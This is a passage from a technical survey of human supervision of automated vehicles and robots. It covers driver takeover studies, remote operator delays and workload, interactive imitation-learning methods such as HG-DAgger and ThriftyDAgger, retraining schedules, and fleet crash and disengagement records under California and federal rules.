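One remedy for late responses is to keep drivers looking at the road. Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018) tested the limits of this remedy in *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, with 106 drivers on a test track. The drivers supervised highly reliable automation for 30 minutes while following another car, which then moved out of the lane and revealed a stationary car or a rubbish bag directly ahead.

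Reminders kept the drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel. Some drivers also received explicit instructions about the system's limits and their duty to supervise it. Still, 21 of 76 drivers hit the object while looking at it. With a sample of this size, the true rate could be anywhere from about 19 to 39 per cent. The count also combines drivers who hit a car with drivers who ran over a bag, which is less clearly a mistake.

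Victor and colleagues at Volvo Cars attribute the crashes to mistaken expectations. The drivers saw the object but did not understand that they had to act, presumably because half an hour of faultless driving had led them to expect the car to respond. A camera that checks where the driver is looking would not have detected the problem. This is a serious problem for Level 2 systems, whose safety depends on the driver stepping in without being asked.

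False alarms can instead lead people to stop using automation. In interviews for *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements*, one user described a car that suddenly braked from 80 to about 40 miles per hour on a motorway in perfect weather. This person then did not use the automation for about a month. Others reported warnings to hold the wheel when their hands were already on it. Interviews cannot establish how common such reactions are, but they show why engineers cannot keep lowering an alarm threshold until the monitor misses nothing. Liang and colleagues note that drivers may also mistake a very early request to take over for a false alarm and ignore it.

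With the monitor in the earlier example of rare danger, someone who drives for an hour a day would get a false alarm roughly every other day and a true one about twice a year. By the time the first true alarm came, this driver might have learned from a hundred false ones that nothing happens after an alarm.

### What a short session leaves out

Laboratory sessions do not last for months, and participants generally know that the experiment is about automated driving. In the meta-analysis, 92 of the 129 studies also tested the same people under several conditions. People take over about 1 s faster the second time than the first, so published averages probably understate how long a surprised driver takes. At 30 m/s, a car travels 30 m in that time. Simulators can also bias results in the opposite direction, because people who know they cannot be hurt have less reason to hurry.

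The automated drives are short as well. Participants in *Exploring the Temporal Design of Olfactory-Auditory Takeover Reminders in SAE Level 3* (2026) had 20 minutes of monotonous automated driving, and those on Volvo's test track had 30. Bainbridge estimated that attention begins to fail after about half an hour, which is roughly when these experiments end. They cannot show how a driver behaves after a year without a problem.

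Experimenters also tend to announce failures clearly. About 93 per cent of the averages in the meta-analysis come from conditions with a takeover request. In *The arousal paradox in critical task performance in automated driving*, some people were allowed to sleep in a simulated car. The car raised the backrest, displayed a red steering wheel, sounded a tone and announced aloud that the automation would switch off in 30 seconds. A slipping camera mount gives no such signal, and a monitor may not detect it. *Impact of Partially Automated Driving Functions on Forensic Accident Reconstruction* came closer to a real fault. It used recordings of two production systems to simulate a car drifting into the oncoming lane in a bend, but regular oncoming traffic reminded the participants to stay alert.

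The comparisons between conditions are therefore more trustworthy than the takeover times themselves. Holding a phone very likely slows a real takeover too, but perhaps not by 1.33 seconds.

### Remote operators

A remote operator who helps a driverless car from a control room cannot feel it move and sees only what its cameras show. Mutzenich (2022) argues in a doctoral thesis that remote operators will inevitably have less *situation awareness* than someone in the vehicle. Situation awareness means noticing what is around the car, understanding it and predicting what will happen next.

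In *Situation Awareness in Remote Operators of Autonomous Vehicles*, Mutzenich, Durant and colleagues (2021) studied what people take in from video by showing ten participants eight driving scenes from motorways, country roads and residential streets. When each video stopped, the participants described what was happening and what could happen next. A direct question about a cyclist, for example, would hint that the cyclist matters, and open descriptions avoid this. But the participants did not have to act on what they saw, so the study records what people notice and does not measure how safely they could help a car.

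Network delay makes the remote operator's view out of date and makes the vehicle respond late to every command. In *A Neural Network Based Teleoperation for Remote Controlled Vehicles* (2026), commands took about 0.1 seconds to reach the vehicle over a 4G network, and signals took 0.3 seconds to come back. Such delays matter more at higher speeds. At 50 km/h, a car travels 5.6 m in those 0.4 seconds.

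Researchers who tested longer delays kept the vehicles slow. *5G-Enabled Teleoperated Driving* (2025) measured delays of up to 0.75 seconds between turning the remote wheel and the vehicle's response. It concludes that its system is safe only below 20 km/h, the speed at which a vehicle travels about 4 m during that delay. Sauvain, in *When no one is behind the wheel*, describes Swiss tests in which operators steered two vehicles through slalom and parking courses at no more than 6 km/h. Delays of up to 0.85 seconds, during which a vehicle at that speed travels about 1.4 m, did not noticeably impair their steering. At 1 to 1.25 seconds, they could still steer but had to concentrate harder. The Swiss team knew of no tested approach for higher speeds.

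A remote driver risks overcorrecting in the same way as the lane-keeping car with delayed steering, and driving slowly limits how much each error grows before a correction takes effect. *Feasibility Assessment of Remote Driving via Latency Analysis* (2026) cites earlier work finding that variable delays are harder to handle than constant ones. This is probably because people can learn to allow for a constant delay but not for one that keeps changing.

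The leaders of the Swiss project told Sauvain that delay has almost no effect on safety in remote assistance, where the car still does the driving. This is plausible when a car is waiting behind a plastic bag. But if an operator approves a gap in moving traffic, the gap may close before the approval reaches the car, so the car must still check that the gap is open.

### One person and many machines

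Remote operation saves little labour if every vehicle needs its own operator. A common estimate of how many machines one person can handle is the *fan-out*, the average time between a machine's requests divided by the average time needed to deal with a request. *FleetScape* (2026), a study of people supervising drone fleets, estimated that each drone would lose its satellite positioning about once every 1,050 seconds. In pilot studies, flying a drone by hand until the problem was over took about 33 seconds, and the researchers added 5 seconds for understanding the situation. For these faults alone, the fan-out is 1,050/38, or about 27 drones.

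That figure assumes requests never overlap. Each drone needs help 3.6 per cent of the time. If requests come at random and independently, two or more drones in a fleet of 27 would need help at once about 26 per cent of the time, compared with 5 per cent for ten drones and 1 per cent for five. The operators also had to replan routes, which took 51 seconds each time, and restart drones after charging. The researchers chose fleets of 5, 10 and 15 for their experiment.

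People can sometimes manage several requests at once. In *Introducing ROADS* (2025), Colley, Westhauser and colleagues had 23 people guide simulated cars past roadworks, with up to four requests at a time. Participants were more satisfied with two requests than with one, and the cars' paths did not become clearly more erratic as the number rose. Participants preferred planning a path for the car, and they resolved the fewest requests when they had to guide its trajectory. However, cars stuck at roadworks can usually wait, so the experiment does not show how many urgent requests a person could handle.

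*Overloaded, underloaded or in control* (2025) studied monitoring separately from resolving problems. In the experiment, 24 people monitored between three and nine simulated cars in a suburban setting and passed any that needed help to another operator. Situation awareness was highest with five cars, and overall monitoring was best with five to seven. Participants could cope with nine for a while. With only three, they tended to micromanage and handed over cars that did not need help. Too little work can therefore also lead to mistakes, which fits Bainbridge's view that monitoring is a poor job for a person.

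The best number of cars per operator in practice depends on how often the cars need help and whether they need it at the same time. If a power cut switched off a district's traffic signals, every driverless car there could request help within a few minutes, and an operator who normally copes with seven cars would have a queue of them waiting.

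## Experiments on collecting new data and retraining after deployment

A driverless car that needs help at the same roadworks every morning will keep adding to the operators' queue until its policy can handle the roadworks. Retraining the policy on data from deployment can make these requests unnecessary. How well this works depends on which data engineers keep and when they retrain.

### Which data to keep

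A random sample of driving contains ordinary conditions in their true proportions but very few dangerous moments. In a million minutes of driving, the monitor from the earlier example of rare danger would flag 95 of the 100 dangerous minutes, along with about 10,000 safe ones. A random sample as large as the flagged set would contain about one dangerous minute. But the flagged set omits the other five dangerous minutes. If the monitor keeps missing the same kind of danger, retraining on the cases it flags will not correct how the policy handles that danger.

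Logs of either kind record what the policy did, which may well have been wrong in a dangerous moment. A human correction records a better action for the difficult situation. Researchers have mostly worked on corrections, and their methods differ in who decides when the person takes over, what the system records and how much weight each recording gets in training.

### Human-gated and robot-gated DAgger

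In the original DAgger algorithm, an expert gives the right action for each state while the policy does some or all of the driving. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018), in *HG-DAgger*, objected that people steer badly under these conditions because they rely on feeling the car respond. If the system carries out only some of their commands, the steering seems to lag and they may overcorrect.

In the human-gated version, the expert takes over when the car seems to be in danger, drives it back to safety and returns control. The system records only the driving under human control and adds it to the earlier data, weighting every example equally.

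Kelly and colleagues tested HG-DAgger on a two-lane road with stationary cars about 30 m apart. The policy received positions and distances instead of images. Every method started with 10,000 recorded actions and added about 2,000 in each of five rounds. In simulation, HG-DAgger reduced collisions and road departures faster than DAgger, whose results became unstable in later rounds as the policy took over more of the driving. On a real car with simulated obstacles, behaviour cloning left the road six times and hit one obstacle in about a kilometre. DAgger left the road once and hit one obstacle, while HG-DAgger did neither. Kelly and colleagues warn that the real-car test was too small to support strong statistical conclusions.

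The takeovers also helped set an alarm threshold. The policy was an ensemble of networks, and the system recorded how much they disagreed each time the expert took over. The threshold was the average disagreement over the last quarter of takeovers. Simulated cars that started with disagreement above the threshold had 12 times the collision rate of those that started below it.

Human gating requires someone to watch constantly and react quickly. Recording begins only when that person takes over, so a late takeover shows how to recover from a bad position but not how to avoid it.

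*ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) lets the robot decide when to request human help. The engineer sets a target rate of requests, such as 1 per cent of steps. At that setting, the robot asks for help when either its novelty score or its risk score is above the 99th percentile of that score's values in states already visited. Novelty is measured by disagreement in an ensemble, and risk is the estimated chance of not completing the task. The person keeps control until the policy's actions would be close to theirs and the risk is below its median. This leads to fewer but longer interventions. Because each score can trigger requests at 1 per cent of steps, the total can reach about 2 per cent, as it did in one test.

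The table shows results for a simulated arm that had to thread a ring over a peg. The counts of human work are averages over successful training episodes.

| Method | Interventions per episode | Human actions per episode | Later successes without help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | None | None | 24 of 100 |
| HG-DAgger | 1.5 | 20 | 57 of 100 |
| ThriftyDAgger, novelty only | 1.0 | 8 | 49 of 100 |
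| ThriftyDAgger, risk only | 0.8 | 35 | 49 of 100 |
| ThriftyDAgger, both | 0.9 | 44 | 73 of 100 |

The full ThriftyDAgger method interrupted people less often than HG-DAgger but recorded twice as many human actions, so some of its advantage may come from having more data. A study with ten people gives better evidence that it saves human effort. Each person supervised three simulated robots, which completed 9.2 tasks on average with ThriftyDAgger and 5.1 with HG-DAgger. ThriftyDAgger needed slightly fewer human actions and let people play a memory game between requests, while HG-DAgger required them to watch all three robots throughout.

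Robot gating works well only if its scores are accurate. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) notes that ThriftyDAgger depends on accurate estimates of both novelty and risk.

### From Sirius to ARMADA

Corrections are usually a small part of what a robot records, so engineers may want them to count for more. *Robot Learning on the Job* (2022) presents Sirius, a system that weights training examples according to human interventions. Suppose 10,000 recorded steps include 500 of human correction. With equal weights, the corrections make up 5 per cent of the training signal. To make up half, each must count 19 times as much as an ordinary step. Sirius also retrains within a limited memory, so it cannot keep all the data. It still needs a person to watch the robot, though its developers hoped automatic error detection would remove that need.

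Sirius-Fleet, described in *Multi-Task Interactive Robot Fleet Learning with Visual World Models* (2024), adds such detection and retrains both the policy and its anomaly predictors after each round of deployment. The tests covered 12 simulated and 10 real tasks and measured success with and without human help separately. These success rates can differ widely. In the ring task, ThriftyDAgger succeeded in all 20 attempts with help available and in 73 of 100 without it.

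*ARMADA* (Yu, Lv and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which one person can serve several robots. Its failure detector, FLOAT, compares the policy's internal features over the whole run so far with those from each recorded demonstration. For each demonstration, it uses optimal transport to find the pairing of moments with the smallest total difference. The score is the difference from the closest demonstration. A brief odd moment therefore raises the score less than a lasting departure from the task.

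When the score passes a threshold, the robot joins a queue for the next free operator. It then moves back to the most recent point where its score was at most a fifth of the current value, while a person restores the scene, for example by collecting spilled marbles. Without this reset, nobody could demonstrate a useful recovery after many of the failures.

Yu and colleagues report that FLOAT's balanced accuracy averaged nearly 95 per cent on four real tasks, over 20 per cent better than STAC. That average is hard to reconcile with the 94.5 per cent they report for pouring marbles and the 80.2 per cent for hanging up a mug, because even perfect scores on the other two tasks would bring the average only to 93.7 per cent.

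After two rounds of retraining with ARMADA, the policies' success rates had risen by an average of 25.9 percentage points, more than four times the gain with Sirius. The share of human intervention fell by 23.3 points with ARMADA, compared with 8.8 with Sirius. ARMADA had more room to reduce intervention because moving robots back and resetting scenes initially required more of it.

In a separate test, three robots folded towels among different distracting objects during three 20-minute rounds. They collected more than twice as much human correction data as a single robot in the same time, and the policy retrained on this data did better in an unfamiliar scene. The single robot worked in only one of the three settings, so the test does not separate the effect of more data from the effect of more varied data.

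In the failures that remained after retraining, the policy often misjudged how the mug was turned or how deeply the gripper held a cup. As in Spencer and colleagues' hard regime, more corrections of the same kind are unlikely to help if the cameras do not clearly show these differences.

### When a correction should begin

An expert can take over too early as well as too late. In *TimelyDAgger* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026), a simulated arm had to open a drawer and pick up an object lying in an unfamiliar pose. The policy could already open the drawer. When the expert took over at the start, much of the recording showed this existing skill, and success after retraining was 42 per cent. When the expert waited until step 80, success was 78 per cent with the same number of recorded actions.

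The TimelyDAgger method raises an alarm when the policy's internal features depart from the patterns found in successful demonstrations. After each takeover, it lowers the alarm threshold if the expert first had to undo the robot's last movement, since the alarm came too late. It raises the threshold if the policy would have made the same movements as the expert, since the alarm came too early.

Zhao and colleagues compared four ways of collecting the same amount of expert data in 15 combinations of task and policy. After retraining, success in the new conditions averaged 70 per cent with TimelyDAgger, 52 per cent with Diff-DAgger (an earlier robot-gated method), 49 per cent with complete demonstrations recorded in the new conditions, and 47 per cent with human-gated corrections. Human-gated corrections outperformed complete demonstrations in only three of the 15 combinations, so corrections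 are not automatically better than ordinary demonstrations.

These simulations used a scripted expert instead of a person. It took over according to a fixed rule triggered by failure, so an attentive person might have stepped in earlier. TimelyDAgger again did best on a real robot plugging in a cable, but those results come from "selected sequences" of 30 trials, which makes them weak evidence.

Another way to get more from each correction is to generate variations of it. *Policy-Calibrated DAgger* (Wang and Kantor, 2026) shifts the robot's recorded positions by random amounts and computes a smooth path back to the expert's movement. It matches the size of the shifts to an estimate of how far the policy typically strays. Unlike DART, which adds noise while the expert is demonstrating, this method leaves the expert undisturbed.

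In a simulation of a flat, three-jointed arm moving among obstacles, behaviour cloning succeeded in 68 per cent of attempts. Five rounds of HG-DAgger raised this to 87.3 per cent, or 89.3 per cent with the calibrated variations. Averaged over the rounds, the variations added 2.8 points. They did about as well as the best fixed noise level, which engineers would otherwise have to find by trial. With the largest noise setting, success after five rounds was 84.8 per cent, lower than for HG-DAgger without added noise.

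In the second test, an arm had to reach for a lever in a cramped engine bay. HG-DAgger had success rates of 57 and 58 per cent in two rounds, no better than behaviour cloning at 58 per cent. Most failures were collisions within the first second, which left little time for a correction. The calibrated method reached 69 and then 63 per cent, each with a standard error of more than 4 percentage points. All of this was in simulation, with a path planner as the expert.

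### Learning from success and failure

Copying corrections makes no use of failed attempts, and little use of the robot's own successes. Reinforcement learning can use both, because it learns from how each attempt turned out. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π∗0.6*, apply it to a VLA policy from the company Physical Intelligence. Their method, Recap, works as follows:

1. The robot attempts the task. A person labels each attempt a success or a failure, and an expert may correct mistakes along the way.
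2. A second network, the value function, learns to predict how many more steps the robot needs in order to succeed. Failed attempts count as extremely long.
3. Each action receives a positive label if it led to enough progress compared with that prediction, and a negative one otherwise. Human corrections always receive a positive label.
4. The policy trains on all the data, with the label as an extra input. In use, that input is set to positive.

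Suppose the value function predicts that 100 steps remain and, ten steps later, predicts that 80 remain. The robot has made 20 steps' worth of progress in ten steps, so those actions score +10.

Amin and colleagues tested the method on folding laundry, assembling boxes and making espresso. On the hardest of these tasks, successes per hour more than doubled and the failure rate roughly halved. One robot made espresso for 13 hours, and another folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for more than two hours without interruption. These runs demonstrate endurance, but running time alone is not enough to calculate a failure rate.

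In *Learning while Deploying*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) updated a policy while the robots were working. Sixteen two-armed robots shared one policy and sent data from their attempts to a central computer, which returned a new version every 50 training steps. Four tasks involved restocking groceries. The other four were making tea, juice and cocktails and packing shoes, and each typically took three to five minutes. Each method that learned during deployment had four hours, which gave it about 60 robot-hours of data.

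| Training | Grocery tasks | Long tasks | All eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.76 |
| HG-DAgger | 0.96 | 0.73 | 0.85 |
| Recap, as reimplemented by Wang and colleagues | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| Their method, stored data only | 0.97 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Their method, after four hours of deployment | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.95 |

Stored data accounted for 0.12 of the total 0.19 improvement, before the four hours of deployment began. Those data included failures of older policies and sessions in which people deliberately explored how things go wrong. The deployment added 0.07 overall and 0.12 on the long tasks.

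The scores for long tasks are averages over steps, with half a point for a step that needed a second try, so a score of 0.91 does not mean that 91 per cent of attempts succeeded. If each step of a six-step task went perfectly 91 per cent of the time, independently of the others, only 57 per cent of attempts would be flawless.

*Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) studies shared updates from up to 96 robots without further expert actions. It keeps the collection time per robot fixed, so larger fleets supply more data in total.

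### Retraining on a schedule or on a trigger

Suppose that each round of retraining costs c and resets the policy's losses to zero, after which the loss per day grows steadily at rate a. The losses over an interval of T days add up to aT²/2. Dividing both costs by T gives

average cost per day = c/T + aT/2

The first term falls as T grows and the second rises. Setting the derivative, −c/T² + a/2, to zero gives the best interval:

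T = √(2c/a)

With c = 400 and a = 2 per day squared, the retraining interval T is 20 days and the average cost is 40 a day. Retraining every 10 or every 40 days would raise the cost to 50 a day, so the interval need not be exact. A larger risk is that losses may not grow steadily. In the lane-keeping model, early wear moved the car only slightly and later wear moved it a lot, so an interval based on the first few weeks would be too long.

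A sudden change can cause a large loss when retraining follows a fixed schedule. If a knock to the camera adds a loss of 100 a day, and the next retraining is on average 10 days away, the total loss averages 1,000 and can reach 2,000 if the knock comes just after an update. A trigger that detects the change within two days limits this loss to 200, but the extra round of retraining adds 400. If the knock added a loss of less than 50 a day, waiting for the scheduled retraining would be better on average. This comparison somewhat favours the trigger because it assumes that engineers can gather enough new data immediately.

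A trigger fails if it misses the change, as a monitor that checks only images could miss worn steering. With the same steady drift and no retraining, losses over 100 days add up to 10,000, compared with a total cost of 4,000 on the 20-day schedule. Engineers can combine the trigger with the schedule and retrain when the trigger fires or after 20 days, whichever comes first.

Jadhav and colleagues made a related comparison using a failure monitor instead of a control policy. One version discarded its old training and retrained on recent episodes whenever a statistical test detected drift. It ranked failures less accurately than a monitor that never changed on all five simulated test sets, with an AUROC 0.02 to 0.05 lower. Starting again with few examples apparently hurt performance more than using recent data helped.

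On recorded runs of real robot arms, the triggered version scored exactly the same as the unchanging monitor for three of the four policies, probably because the trigger never fired. A restart at the true moment of change would have helped. Averaged over all four policies, a monitor retrained between rounds of deployment scored 0.625, and the triggered one scored 0.543. Updating a control policy takes far more data and testing than updating a small monitor, so these figures don't show which approach is better for policies.

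### What an update can break

Retraining only on recent data can make a policy forget older conditions. For example, a lane-keeping policy retrained only on data from a car with a worn steering joint could overcorrect once a garage replaces the joint.

The usual protection is to mix old data with new. Zhao and colleagues draw every training batch from both in a fixed ratio, and Wang and colleagues combine stored and recent attempts. Amin and colleagues keep all the data for a task and restart each round from the original pre-trained model, because this helped prevent the policy from drifting over several rounds.

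Mixing old and new data works well when the same image requires the same action in both, but this may no longer be true after a camera turns. Suppose an image that used to require a steering angle of 0 degrees now requires 2. A network trained to minimise squared error on an equal mixture will output 1 degree, which is wrong for both camera positions. Engineers then have to remove the old images, correct them for the new camera angle or give the policy an input that identifies the camera position.

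A policy can also learn the operator's mistakes. Amin and colleagues label every human correction as good, though they acknowledge that even experts cannot guarantee consistent quality when they interrupt a running robot. In tests by Wang and colleagues, HG-DAgger lowered the tea-making score from 0.64 to 0.60, and they suggest inconsistent corrections as a likely reason. The risk may be greater on the road, where drivers who take over in a hurry sometimes brake or steer too hard. A system that records every takeover as an example to copy would teach the policy to do the same.

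Selecting flagged cases distorts how common things appear to be. Suppose one dark patch in 100 is a real obstacle and the rest are shadows. If the car stores every obstacle but only 1 per cent of the shadows, the training data contain about equal numbers of each. A policy that cannot tell them apart would then treat each patch as equally likely to be an obstacle or a shadow, and brake far too often. Counting each stored shadow 100 times restores the true proportions, but this requires a record of how likely the system was to keep each example. A random sample of unflagged driving can also reveal what the monitor misses.

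Engineers need to test each new version of the policy on every task, because an overall average can hide a decline on one of them. HG-DAgger raised the average over Wang and colleagues' eight tasks from 0.76 to 0.85, but tea-making got worse. Engineers also need to recheck the monitor, since a threshold set on the old policy's features may not suit the new one. Wang and colleagues list as a limitation that their method does not explicitly address safety during operation, which matters more when robots receive new versions within hours.

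Rare failures make testing slow. Thirty successes in thirty attempts are compatible with a failure rate of nearly 10 per cent. It takes about 300 attempts without a failure to show with 95 per cent confidence that a policy fails in fewer than one attempt in 100, and about 30,000 to show the same for one in 10,000. These tests add to the cost of every update. If they raise c from 400 to 1,600, the best retraining interval in the example doubles to 40 days, and the car spends more time on a policy that no longer matches its condition.

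## Records from deployed fleets

A large fleet can complete thirty thousand trips in a day, while a test team would need a long time to make that many attempts without a failure. Waymo's driverless taxis were making more than a million passenger trips a month in California by September 2025, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). Fleets also encounter real wear, weather and roadworks, which experimenters can only imitate. But their public records cover takeovers by test drivers, crashes and, since 2026, cars that get stuck, not how often a policy met conditions unlike its training data.

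### California's disengagement reports

From 2014, California required companies that test automated cars to report each year how often a safety driver took over because of a technical failure or another concern, known as a *disengagement*. *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026), from the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), covers December 2024 to November 2025, when companies drove more than 9 million test miles. *New CA DMV Numbers Show Uber Robotaxi Partner Nuro Could Not Go*, from the advocacy group Consumer Watchdog, gives totals for three of the companies.

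| Company | Test miles | Disengagements | Miles per disengagement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zoox | 1,213,646 | 20 | 60,682 |
| Waymo | 3,346,709 | 174 | 19,234 |
| Nuro | 157,561 | 244 | 646 |

The table does not show that Zoox has the best policy. A company can improve its figure by testing on easy streets or by telling its drivers to intervene later, and the California DMV warns that the reports are not designed for comparing companies. Changes within one company are also hard to interpret. Nuro's miles per disengagement fell from 2,044 the year before to 646, which is far too large a drop to be chance. But its system may have become less reliable, its routes harder or its drivers more cautious, and the totals are consistent with any of these explanations.

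The reports also leave out all driving under a deployment permit, which a company needs to run a commercial service. Waymo drove 61.5 million miles in California between 2023 and the third quarter of 2025, so most of its ordinary service never appeared in them.

In April 2026, California abolished disengagement reports. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* (2026) explains that they included precautionary and routine interventions and gave no meaningful insight into safety. Companies must now report these events instead:

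- System failures, in which a malfunction keeps the automation from driving reliably. During testing, a failure counts if the test driver takes over in response.
- Immobilisations, in which a driverless car stops in a traffic lane, cannot continue, and needs someone to retrieve it or drive it, on the spot or remotely.
- Hard braking during tests on roads with a limit of 35 mph or more. The car must lose at least 3 m/s of speed and decelerate at more than 5 m/s² for at least half a second.

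Companies must also report their mileage and crashes, in deployment as well as testing. The immobilisation reports are an improvement because, according to the California State Assembly, the DMV previously learned of such incidents only from social media and the news. Each report includes how long the car was stopped and whether several of the company's cars were stuck at once, which could reveal a change that affects a whole fleet.

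The new categories can omit takeovers that are relevant to distribution shift, though. Suppose a safety driver takes the wheel because the car is following old lane markings that a road crew has painted over. Every component works as designed, so the company might not class the event as a system failure. The old reports would have included it, along with many takeovers unrelated to unfamiliar conditions.

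### Federal crash reports

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, has collected crash reports since 2021 under its Standing General Order. The order covers crashes in which the automation was on at any point in the 30 seconds beforehand, so a company cannot leave out a crash on the grounds that a person took over just before it.

Wiacek (2026), in *Characterization of ADS Performance by Pre-Crash Movement and Crash Type*, analysed 1,493 crashes from July 2021 to June 2025 involving vehicles at Level 3 or above. In about 60 per cent of the crashes with the automation on, the automated vehicle was standing still. Rear-end collisions were the most common type, and in 97 per cent of them another vehicle ran into the automated one.

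The data also include some late takeovers. In 16 rear-end or same-direction sideswipe crashes, an automated car with a safety driver hit another vehicle, and in 14 of them the driver had deliberately switched off the automation before the impact. Successful interventions leave no crash to report, so these counts do not show that the takeovers caused the crashes.

Companies reported 927 crashes in the year before the California State Assembly's June 2026 paper. This total is hard to compare with earlier ones because NHTSA raised the reporting threshold for minor damage in June 2025. In a letter to NHTSA, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS, 2026) also complained of duplicate records, missing narratives and many incidents too minor for a human driver to report. It asked NHTSA to require monthly mileage by location. Without mileage, a company that doubles its fleet and its crashes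 looks more dangerous even though its crash rate is unchanged.

### Crash rates compared with human drivers

Waymo is the main subject of comparisons between the crash rates of driverless cars and human drivers because it publishes its driverless mileage voluntarily. By the end of June 2026, it had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. It reports 82 per cent fewer crashes with any injury than human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 95 per cent fewer with a serious injury or death, or about 3 such crashes compared with 58 expected at the human rate.

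In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) independently compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety. They read the accounts of 736 crashes from July 2021 to December 2024, involving several companies, and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. They found that 22 per cent definitely or possibly met that standard. Waymo's cars had 68 per cent fewer of these reportable crashes per mile than human drivers in the same areas and years. They rear-ended other vehicles 91 per cent less often and were rear-ended 40 per cent less often.

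The two comparisons differ much more by city. The table shows how far Waymo's crash rate was below or above the human rate. The city figures in the last column come from AutoGuide's *Waymo Robotaxis Crash 68% Less Than Humans. Just Not in Texas*.

| Area | Crashes with any injury (Waymo) | Crashes worth reporting to police (Teoh and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | −71% | −76% |
| Los Angeles | −65% | −71% |
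| San Francisco | −90% | −35% |
| Austin | −84% | +4% |
| All areas studied | −82% | −68% |

The Austin figure in the last column comes from a small sample. In San Francisco, the choice of which human drivers to compare against probably explains much of the gap. Waymo adjusts the human rate to reflect the parts of the city where its cars drive most, while Teoh and colleagues used the average for the whole urban area, including its quieter suburbs. The comparisons also cover different periods and kinds of crash. Both comparisons support the conclusion that Waymo's cars crash less than human drivers overall, but the size of the advantage depends heavily on the method.

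Neither supports any conclusion about other companies' cars, or about motorways, which both leave out of the human figures.

### Remote assistance at seven companies

A driverless car's crash record also reflects the work of people in control rooms. In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey sent 14 questions about this work to Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), which his office published in March, reports that all seven refused to disclose how often their remote staff intervene.

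The companies say that these operators generally give guidance, approve a proposed action or clarify a confusing scene, while the car does the driving. They also say that the car can reject bad advice. Zoox stated that its vehicle would not act on guidance that "conflicts with reality or presents a safety risk". But a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus after an operator gave it wrong information. Tesla also lets its operators take direct control, as a last step, and drive the car at up to 10 mph.

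Waymo reported about 70 agents on duty for some 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43. This roughly limits how many requests for help the fleet can make. If each request took 30 seconds and the agents never paused, they could answer 8,400 an hour, nearly three per vehicle. The true rate must be lower, because agents need spare time to answer promptly when requests coincide. The staffing figure doesn't establish the actual rate, since it would fit either one request per vehicle per hour or one per month.

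The companies' answers on network delay varied widely. The table adds how far a car travels at 50 km/h during each delay.

| Company | One-way delay | Distance at 50 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| May Mobility, average | 100–140 ms | 1.4–1.9 m |
| May Mobility, worst case | 500 ms | 6.9 m |
| Waymo, operators in the US | 150 ms | 2.1 m |
| Waymo, operators overseas | 250 ms | 3.5 m |
| Nuro | 200 ms | 2.8 m |
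| Motional, car to operator | 300 ms | 4.2 m |
| Motional, operator to car | 80 ms | 1.1 m |
| Zoox, worst case | 333 ms | 4.6 m |
| Aurora and Tesla | Not disclosed | |

The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey considers the longer delays a serious risk but acknowledges that no research has established how long a delay must be to make remote assistance dangerous. Several companies said their cars are designed to reach a minimal risk condition if they cannot contact an operator in time.

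Qualifications also varied between companies. Half of Waymo's remote staff work overseas and need only a local driving licence, whereas nearly all operators at the other companies hold a US one. The senator's office argues that foreign licence holders may not know US traffic rules. The concern is reasonable, but the inquiry has no data on whether these operators make more mistakes.

### Robots at work

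Public records of robots at work come mostly from their makers. In November 2025, Figure, which builds humanoid robots, published an account of an 11-month deployment at a BMW car plant. The company reported that its robots ran for more than 1,250 hours and loaded more than 90,000 metal parts for welding. Its targets for each shift were to place more than 99 per cent of parts correctly and to need no human intervention. These were targets rather than results, and a 99 per cent success rate would still allow 900 errors in 90,000 parts.

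Figure reported that the forearm failed more often than any other part, and it redesigned the wrist electronics for its next model. This is useful evidence that the hardware a policy controls changes after training. However, a list of failed parts does not show whether the robot's movements had become less accurate before the forearm broke. To establish that, Figure would have to publish dated records of placement errors, interventions and repairs.

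### What the rules require in service

The United Nations rules adopted in June 2026 require manufacturers to monitor driverless vehicles in service and report on them. California's rules are more specific about what happens when a car meets conditions it cannot handle. To deploy driverless cars, a company must submit the following to the California DMV:

- a description of how the car reacts outside its operational design domain, and how it recognises bad weather that requires it to stop;
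- certification that it continuously monitors the vehicle and its communication link, and a description of what happens if the link fails;
- a description of how the car comes to a controlled stop after a system failure, away from moving traffic where practicable;
- certification that it updates its maps as roads change.

For cars sold or leased to the public, the owner's guide must also explain how the automation behaves if sensor damage degrades its performance. This nearly covers the case of the knocked camera, but only if the car or its owner notices the damage. The listed requirements set no maximum miss rate for the monitor.

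Remote assistants in California must have a valid driving licence, and the DMV told the California State Assembly that a foreign licence qualifies. Since July 2026, remote staff must also answer calls from emergency services within 30 seconds. The DMV can now reduce a company's fleet, hours or area, or restrict operations to certain weather. Previously, it could only suspend the company's permit or do nothing. Companies with deployment permits report immobilisations, system failures and mileage every quarter.

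These reports still leave out most remote assistance. If a car stops at a fallen branch, receives guidance and drives on, the event does not count as an immobilisation, because nobody had to retrieve the car or drive it.

A 2025 Texas law, implemented through state DMV rules, also requires operators to hold an authorisation before their automated vehicles carry goods or passengers.

### Why a low crash rate does not measure robustness

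Operators choose the conditions in which their cars drive. Quartz (2026) reports that Waymo's cars use only urban roads that the company has already mapped. A company can also keep its cars parked during a storm while human drivers stay on the road. These precautions make the service safer, but they also make its crash rate a poor guide to how the policy would perform in the conditions the company avoids.

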